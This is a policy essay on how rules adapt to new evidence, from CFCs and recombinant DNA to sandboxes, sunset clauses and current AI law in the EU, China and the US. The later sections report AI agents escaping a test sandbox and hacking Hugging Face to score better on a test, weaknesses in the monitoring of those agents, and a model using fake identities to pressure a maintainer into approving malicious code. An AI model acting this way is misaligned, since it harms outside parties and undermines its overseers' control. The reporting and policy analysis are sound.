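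In early March 1988 Du Pont, the largest producer of CFCs, told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists led by NASA concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole. Within three weeks of its statement to the senators, Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments then tightened their limits on CFCs twice.

| Year of agreement | Cuts in the main CFCs for richer countries, compared with 1986 |
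|---|---|
| 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% by 1993, 50% by 1998 |
| 1990 | 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 |
| 1992 | 75% by 1994, 100% by 1996 |

Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund set up in 1990 helped them pay for the change. The treaty also allowed exceptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers.

### Panels and adjustments

Governments must reassess the Montreal Protocol's limits at least every four years, using reports from three expert panels. One panel studies the ozone layer, another studies the effects of ultraviolet light on people and nature, and the third assesses which substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals are ready and what they cost. Many members of the third panel are engineers from companies that make or use the chemicals. Their employers have a financial stake in the panel's findings, but the engineers can judge whether a substitute works in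 practice, such as whether a new solvent will clean a circuit board.

Members can then change the limits through what the treaty calls an adjustment. Any proposal must reach them at least six months before they meet. They try to agree unanimously. As a last resort, a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice of it. No country has to ratify it, and even those that voted against it must comply. Members have made adjustments at seven meetings, most recently in 2018.

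Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In November 1992 members adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting in Copenhagen. The adjustments took effect the following September and bound every member, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The amendment took effect in June 1994. In 2016 members adopted an amendment adding hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many products. These chemicals don't destroy ozone, but they strongly warm the climate. The United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

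Researchers can also measure CFCs in the air, which gives the treaty a source of data that no company or government can easily falsify. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities cracked down.

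### Why CFCs were an easier case

A few dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, and Du Pont alone made about a quarter, so governments had few factories to watch. The largest producers were also well placed to sell the substitutes, and a global ban removed competition from cheaper CFCs. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that refused to join. By contrast, thousands of companies produce fossil fuels, and many have nothing comparable to sell instead.

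Even so, 22 years passed between the hypothesis and the end of production in richer countries. The procedure worked quickly after 1987, but CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists projected in a 2022 assessment that Antarctic ozone would not recover until around 2066. If governments had included a similar procedure in the spray-can bans, rising sales of CFCs for other uses could have triggered a review years before anyone saw the ozone hole.

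### Loosening: recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned to object because he feared the virus's genes could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone the most worrying experiments of this kind, known as recombinant DNA research, until they could discuss the risks.

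About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes four days of argument. The biologist Sydney Brenner asked whether anyone thought recombinant DNA research carried no hazard at all. He also promoted biological containment, the use of bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the last morning, the scientists agreed to resume most experiments with safeguards matched to the risk. Only four or five voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the earlier call for a pause.

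The next day, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed room.

The evidence soon favoured looser rules. In 1977 experts at a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into this strain and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus. These findings were stronger evidence than the lack of accidents in sealed laboratories, which didn't prove that the same work would be safe on an open bench.

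The NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978, about 18 months after the Falmouth meeting. The 1976 guidelines had no set procedure for changing them, so officials had to work one out while Congress was considering new laws and the public was still alarmed. The NIH relaxed the rules quickly in the early 1980s, as laboratories gained experience. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) notes that the feared dangers had not appeared by then. The rules probably set the research back by no more than two or three years.

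### Scientists as their own regulators

Critics objected that the people who wanted to do the experiments had also written the rules. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the Asilomar meeting an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the work on their own, and asking them to continue the pause until the public had a say. Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH later in 1975 and issued the guidelines, acknowledges that the meeting never formally discussed the letter.

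The organisers of Asilomar also limited the meeting to safety, putting off questions such as whether anyone should alter human genes or use the techniques to make weapons. One of the few non-scientists there later invited many of the meeting's leaders to a reunion, where they agreed that it had succeeded only because of this limit, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015).

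On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council instead paused the riskier experiments and asked a board of local residents to study the subject. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules with a few extra safeguards.

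Ordinary people could follow the safety evidence, and they reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, which makes it less likely that self-interest had badly distorted the safety rules. The scientists also had some reason to be careful, because laboratory workers would have been the first to catch a dangerous germ. The criticism is stronger when applied to the agenda, because knowing how a virus behaves doesn't give anyone special authority on what people should use it for.

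### How few programmes plan for revision

American presidents from Jimmy Carter onwards have ordered agencies to review old rules, but few agencies have a working system for doing so. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) found 32 US initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, that someone had described as a way of revising rules. Only five had both committed in advance to reconsider a policy and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review.

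Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some programmes changed rules without studying how the old ones had worked, while others studied the results but changed nothing. The road safety agency, for example, published a series of reports on the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used the reports to revise a rule.

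The five successes covered air quality, aviation accidents, the safety of medicines already on sale, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The share of all rules that get a proper review must be much smaller than five out of 32, because the researchers started with programmes that already had a reputation for revision, and found many of them by asking around.

The most developed of the five programmes sets limits on common air pollutants. Congress required the EPA to review the science every five years, and outside scientists check the agency's summary before officials consider a new limit. The reviews led the agency to switch from measuring all airborne particles to measuring those under 10 micrometres across, and then those under 2.5, as researchers learned that the smallest particles did the most harm. Congress also paid for ten years of research to prepare for later reviews.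 McCray and colleagues cite estimates which together suggest that controlling fine particles produced about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation, though these figures are very uncertain.

Even this programme often ran late, and the EPA began several reviews only after a court order. McCray and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for the science to change much. When an agency must review a rule before there is anything new to learn, its staff spend time on the review that they could spend writing overdue rules.

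Each of the five programmes separates the people who judge the evidence from those who change the rule. For example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes, but the FAA decides what to do about them. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after faulty cargo doors on DC-10 airliners led to accusations that the FAA and the manufacturer had resisted the board's advice. The board has since made more than 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out over 80% of them. This high rate may overstate how well the system works, since a board can raise it by recommending easy changes.

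### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets people use a new product within limits and under supervision before general rules apply. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016, for financial technology companies. More than 95 other regulators have since copied it, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

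The best-known evaluation is *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024). Companies joined the British sandbox at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in funding at companies that had entered with changes at those that had not. Entry raised the amount of capital companies received by about 15% and their probability of raising any by 50%. Companies that entered were also more likely to survive and obtain patents. In an earlier version of the paper (2020), the gains were smaller for companies whose chief executive already had a background in financial law, which suggests that advice from the regulator was part of the benefit.

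*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found no such gain. It matched 38 sandbox companies with 38 others of the same age and industry. In an average quarter, 17.4% of the sandbox companies raised money, compared with 12.8% of the others. But the sandbox companies' figure fell from 19.6% before they entered the sandbox to 16.2% afterwards. The FCA may therefore have picked companies that were already attractive to investors.

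With so few companies, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight percentage points after entry to a rise of about six. A 50% rise from 19.6% would be almost ten points, more than that range allows, so chance alone does not easily explain the disagreement. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that different methods explain part of it.

They also found that after a company entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry and more of them raised money. This could mean that other companies learned from the FCA's decisions. But the link was statistically significant in only a few of the quarters they tested, and the FCA may have admitted companies from industries that were about to grow anyway.

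The selection problem has probably become worse. The FCA accepted 50 of the first 146 applications, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. In 2025/26 it received 142 applications and accepted 10%, favouring companies that could move quickly towards full authorisation (FCA's *Theme 4*). When a regulator chooses one applicant in ten, the chosen companies' later success is weak evidence that the sandbox helped them. The FCA could learn more about the sandbox's effect by choosing at random among equally good applicants.

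None of these studies measures what regulators learned or whether customers benefited. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a critical review of their first decade, Allen (2025) argues that what regulators learn is skewed. Companies have no reason to apply if they already comply with the law or think it doesn't cover them. Officials who have chosen a company may also start to want it to succeed. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for a 2019 report had significantly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would need, and the report concluded that most questions could be answered without a live test.

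Allen is right that a regulator can learn a lot by talking to companies. But it can't learn from those conversations how customers will behave when a product confuses them or fails. A sandbox is useful for questions like this if the regulator decides beforehand what to measure, publishes the results and says how they could change the general rules. Many sandboxes only help a company get through the existing rules.

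### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, while a review clause requires officials to reconsider the rule but leaves it in force. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in the United States in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by 1981. Most applied to agencies and licensing boards. Around a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws, because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

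In 2019, Idaho accidentally tested a sunset on a larger scale. Its legislature had to renew nearly all the state's regulations every year, and that year it adjourned without doing so, leaving more than 8,000 pages of rules about to expire. The governor reissued most of them temporarily and dropped others, and by the end of the year the state said it had cut or simplified about three-quarters of its rules. Officials had to read every rule because of the deadline, but they had only a few weeks and no time to study which ones worked.

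More preparation can make a sunset more useful, as the law on drug company fees shows. Congress has to renew that law every five years, and it used the 2007 renewal to give the FDA its new powers over drugs already on sale. But the FDA negotiates the terms of each renewal with the companies that pay the fees, so the expiry date also gives those companies regular influence over their regulator.

Opponents of a rule with a sunset clause can end it by blocking its renewal, while a review clause lets supporters keep a rule in place by postponing the review. A sunset clause is therefore better suited to a precaution against an unproven danger, and a review clause to a rule against a known harm, where a lapse could hurt people.

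### Voluntary standards

An industry can change a voluntary standard quickly because no legislature or court has to approve the change, but companies can ignore the standard. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies created a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of the American programme reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, the programme did not expel members that fell behind, so a careless company could join and benefit from the programme's reputation.

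The NIH guidelines worked better because universities could lose research grants by breaking them. Private companies faced no such penalty, though many said they would comply. A government can likewise make a voluntary standard a condition of its purchases and research funding, even if no law covers the technology.

### Investment and lobbying

The main objection to adaptive rules is that companies won't invest if the rules may change. McCray and colleagues suggest that many companies would rather have a bad rule than a changing one, and that agencies find it hard to enforce a rule they may soon relax.

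Whether a company invests can depend on how soon a rule might change. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and would earn 25 a year for six years, but there is a 40% chance that new evidence will lead to a ban. If the ban could come after one year, the expected income is 25 + 0.6 × 125 = 100, and the company would only break even on average. If the government promises not to change the rule for three years, the expected income rises to 75 + 0.6 × 75 = 120, and the factory is worth building. The promise would allow two more years of harm if the product turns out to be dangerous, so a government might keep the power to act sooner against severe dangers.

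Governments can also apply new requirements only to new equipment, which would have spared many half-built nuclear plants. But this gives owners a reason to keep old equipment running. US clean air laws were stricter for new coal plants than for existing ones, so some companies kept their dirtiest plants open for decades.

A disaster or an election can change a rule without warning, so a rule with no review date isn't necessarily more stable than one with a date. The prospect of stricter rules can also encourage useful investment. Du Pont largely stopped its research on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when new limits seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they seemed likely again.

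Regular reviews invite lobbying, and companies can usually afford to attend more of them than campaign groups can. Companies may also change how they behave during a trial if they know the results will determine the rule. It helps to have independent experts judge the evidence and to publish the data.

The Montreal Protocol had this problem with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil and that also destroys ozone. Richer countries had to stop using it by 2005, except where members agreed that a use was critical. American growers of strawberries, tomatoes and other crops pressed for exemptions, and the United States won permission to use more than a third as much in 2005 as it had in 1991. But countries had to reapply for each exemption, and the treaty's technical experts checked whether farmers now had an alternative. By 2016 the American exemptions had shrunk to almost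 nothing.

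## How governments have responded to artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence has changed so quickly that some rules went out of date while legislators were still writing them. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the EU had to add rules for general-purpose models while it was still negotiating the law. China has issued a series of narrow rules rather than one broad law. The United States has state laws and voluntary agreements but no federal law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

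### AI and government on one timeline

| Date | AI | Government |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| March 2022 | | China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| August 2023 | | China's rules on generative AI take effect |
| August 2024 | | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| January 2026 | | California's transparency law takes effect |
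| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills | |
| June 2026 | | President Trump asks companies to let the government assess models before release |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | The EU postpones many of the AI Act's duties |
| November 2026 | METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace | California sues OpenAI over the break-in |
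| December 2026 | | Congress has three major frontier AI proposals before it |

The best public evidence on how fast a leading company is improving its AI models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

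That estimate is rough. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check the central estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers.

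If the faster pace continues, more progress will happen during a delay of any given length than it used to. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 than to 2, so the table uses all three.

| Delay | Months of progress at the old pace, if AI now moves 1.3 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, from draft to force for China's quickest major AI rule | 5 | 8 | 12 |
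| 16 months, the EU's postponement for most high-risk systems | 21 | 32 | 48 |
| 18 months, the wait for most of the SAFE AI Act draft in the US | 23 | 36 | 54 |

A more capable model does not necessarily do more harm, since it may be better at hacking but also better at following safety instructions. The table therefore shows how far the technology could move from what legislators had in mind, but gives little information about the damage done in the meantime.

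### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed duties on high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. A chatbot that can write a poem, a computer program or a diagnosis has no single intended use, so it fitted these categories badly. Some governments had raised this problem in 2021, but it became urgent only after ChatGPT was released. The EU then "scrambled" to modify the proposal, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS.

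In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed for the EU's AI Act to rely on codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, partly because they feared holding back European developers. Under a compromise reached the next month, developers of these models must document them and summarise their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it.

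Duties for general-purpose models, a late addition to the EU's AI Act, began in August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, and the European Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. Most of the duties for high-risk systems, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, still do not apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Time from proposal to new date |
|---|---|---|---|
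| Stand-alone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

The new dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. Legislators changed the dates mainly because companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply. European standards bodies were supposed to finish these in 2025 but ran late, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that many standards and guidelines were still unfinished. The old date would have worked somewhat like a statutory hammer, imposing the duties whether or not the standards were ready.

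Postponement was reasonable, since a company can't easily prove that it meets a standard nobody has written. But it means that a job applicant whom a faulty program rejects in 2027 will have to rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of data, which don't require the maker to test the program first.

The EU took 39 months to turn the original proposal into a law in force, but only eight for the amendment. The deadline helped, and the amendment mostly reduced companies' obligations. The amendment also shows that the EU can act quickly against a familiar kind of harm. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. Negotiators agreed in May to ban "nudifier" apps, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, and the July amendment included the ban. Hardly anyone defended such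 apps, and the harm was clear without a long study.

### China's narrow rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has written rules for one kind of AI at a time. It issues these rules under existing laws on cybersecurity and data, so the national legislature does not have to vote on each set.

| Subject | Public draft | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
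| Synthetic images, voices and text | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| Generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Labels on AI-made content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |

Narrow rules can go out of date quickly. China's rules on synthetic content took effect six weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and three months later the regulator published draft rules for generative AI. But the regulator could also replace narrow rules quickly, while still taking account of criticism. The draft required training data and the models' answers to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version asked developers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted models not offered to the public.

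Developers of chatbots that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. In 2025 it ran a campaign against misuse of AI, and reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products and removing over 960,000 pieces of content in the first stage.

These are the regulator's own counts of its activity, so they are not proof that harm fell. The rules also require AI content to uphold "core socialist values", and an unknown share of enforcement protects the government from criticism rather than the public from harm. China's speed is an imperfect model for other countries. Part of that speed comes from a specialist agency that can write binding rules on a new product, which a democracy could copy. Another part comes from the weakness of courts, opposition parties and the press, which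 in other countries slow down bad rules as well as good ones.

### State laws in the United States

California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. State legislators then shifted their focus from liability to transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect three months later. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on new models when they release them. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

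New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The number of calculations is easy to measure, but more efficient training could produce a dangerous model below the limit. For this reason, the law has a state agency recommend each year, from 2027, whether to change the definitions, though the legislature would still have to pass any change.

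### Why Congress has stalled

Attitudes to AI in Washington changed after April 2026. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed concerns about AI and national security and tried to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) attributes the shift to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. In June, the President issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The review is voluntary, and the order gave the government no power to block a model (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

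Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a long draft called the Great American AI Act and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. But by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

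*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main difference | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | Democratic |
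| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | Democratic |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Binding standards, developer liability and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats, one Republican |

The longest-running obstacle is a dispute over whether a federal law should override state laws. Many companies and Republicans want one national rule instead of fifty. Supporters of state laws fear that Congress will replace them with something weaker. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. The original FRONTIER Act was narrower. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that it would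 have replaced new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures but mostly left states free to regulate how people use AI.

The revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place, which may have met the critics' main objection. The change may also have lost Trahan the support of her Republican partner, Obernolte, who has not formally joined the revised bill, though the two are still talking. Unpassed bills expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control Congress, but they will still need the President's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

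Even if the SAFE AI Act draft passed quickly, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The draft would allow limits on the growth of capabilities, similar to Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, but these would be hard to enforce with present methods. METR had unusually good access to one company, but its estimates of the acceleration still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. A regulator with the same data could struggle to prove that a company had broken a limit. Limits on inputs such as computing power, which the draft also allows, would be easier to check.

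### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

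OpenAI said the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them do better on the test, City & State PA (2026) reported. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system the company had used up to 21 July to monitor its internal agents.

The break-in is a small but clear example of a negative externality, since OpenAI ran the test and another company suffered the intrusion. It was much easier to notice than lead poisoning because the victim was one company with computer records, and the public learned of the attack within weeks. It was harder to find out how many similar incidents had occurred, since OpenAI held most of the evidence.

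California's new law may not have obliged OpenAI to report the break-in. The state laws generally define a critical safety incident as one that causes actual harm, such as death or injury, or one in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls. A near miss, or an attack that costs money but injures nobody, may therefore fall outside the definition, although such events could give regulators their best early warning. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the federal draft did not require actual harm.

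State attorneys general have used their existing powers to investigate OpenAI. In August, a coalition of them demanded information from the company, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They argued in a letter that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sent subpoenas. According to his complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

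Bonta sued on 16 November, 118 days after the announcement. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety and that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal category courts have long applied to polluters. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. In his complaint, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company had identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has yet ruled on either side's claims.

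At the national level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can compel companies to hand over documents that a voluntary reviewer would never see. But it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and it must show that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is different from showing that a model is unsafe.

Criminal law fits the case less well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to attack Hugging Face.

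Governments have so far responded faster to AI than they did to lead or CFCs. Officials took weeks to begin asking questions and four months to reach court. But no binding new rule has followed, and a lawsuit can take years. The only new commitments with early dates are voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies signed an accord with the White House in September, and that the White House published deadlines for them on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027.

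### Who can test the models

Three public bodies do most of the testing or supervision of frontier models in the United States, Britain and the EU: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Britain's AI Security Institute and the European Commission's AI Office. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The figures below are official and mostly from 2024 and 2025.

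| Body | Money | Staff | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million a year set aside by Congress | NIST does not regularly publish a number | Voluntary agreements; no power to block a model |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements; no power to block a model |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million when it was set up | More than 125, including staff who promote AI | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and seek fines of up to 3% of world turnover |

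Congress's spending agreement for 2024 allowed up to $10 million for the institute that later became CAISI, and the 2026 agreement used the same figure. The common claim that CAISI has about $10 million a year matches these earmarks but may understate what the centre spends, because NIST can use other parts of its budget and borrow staff. The British institute's budget is about 8.6 times the $10 million earmark, at $1.30 to the pound, though Britain has a much smaller economy and few frontier developers.

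Britain's testing body has the most money and can examine a model in depth, but it can't stop the model's release. The EU's AI Office has less money but strong legal powers, and the July amendment extended its supervision to some products built on general-purpose models. Its staff also handle research, innovation and the rest of the AI Act, so only some of them can assess a frontier model.

METR's work at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how many experts a regulator would need. It took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. Repeating it every three months at five companies would take about 11 person-years annually. At $300,000 per specialist, including overheads, that would cost a little over $3 million a year, which even CAISI could afford in principle. This estimate is optimistic because METR studied one question and already had experienced staff,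 and it leaves out the computing costs of testing models. Still, there are so few companies that hiring a few dozen excellent people could make a large difference.

A regulator with legal powers could also see and publish more than METR could. METR worked with Anthropic's consent, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. Halfway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

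Testers need skill to avoid causing harm themselves. According to Anthropic's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny, its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test by the UK institute and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

### Four positions and how to test them

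In September, ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and more than a dozen other organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The best argument for acting now is that companies decide how much to disclose when disclosure is voluntary. Anthropic could redact METR's evidence, and California says OpenAI gave thin answers even to subpoenas. Some precautions are also already well understood. Better isolation of dangerous tests would help whatever form AI takes next, much as a pressure test would have helped with steamboat boilers in 1838. The main warning against more detailed rules comes from the EU, whose first draft classified AI by use and missed the models that soon mattered most.

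People who want to build government capacity before imposing legal duties reply that those duties are only as good as the officials who enforce them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory checks before release and concludes that they would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. This strongly supports hiring now, but it does little to justify delaying audit requirements, because companies could start preparing for audits while the government recruits.

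A great advantage of existing law is that governments can use it immediately. Bonta did not need a new statute to investigate OpenAI or take it to court. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to users of ChatGPT. General laws against deception and nuisance also can't go out of date the way a rule about one kind of model can. They are best suited to cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where a rich company harmed an identifiable victim and people soon found out. They would be a poor defence against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

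The case for leaving safety to companies is that they know their models best and can change a procedure in days. OpenAI says it has already patched the flaws in its agent monitoring that affected live systems, although METR has not verified this. The accord's deadlines are weeks away, while the draft SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to apply in full. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid another scandal.

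But AI companies also have commercial reasons to move fast, and they may judge their own models leniently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, is a discouraging precedent for self-regulation.

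Each position implies predictions that people could check within a few years.

| Position | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Mandatory reports and audits will uncover serious incidents that companies had not disclosed | Reports in California and New York add nothing to what companies already publish |
| Build capacity first | Better-funded government testers will find dangers that companies missed, and companies will fix them before release | The testers find little that is new, or companies release the models unchanged |
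| Rely on existing law | Lawsuits will change how companies test models before Congress passes a law | A judge dismisses California's case, or it is still undecided in 2029 |
| Leave it to companies | All six companies will meet their deadlines, and serious escapes will become rarer | A company misses a deadline without consequence, or similar break-ins continue |

A fall in reported incidents could mean that companies had become safer or that they were reporting fewer of their incidents. Counting incidents that outsiders discover and comparing companies' reports with auditors' findings would help show which. The voluntary approach will be tested first, on 31 December 2026. Companies should be able to hire an auditor by then easily, but Stan points out that they have set no date for the auditors to finish their work.
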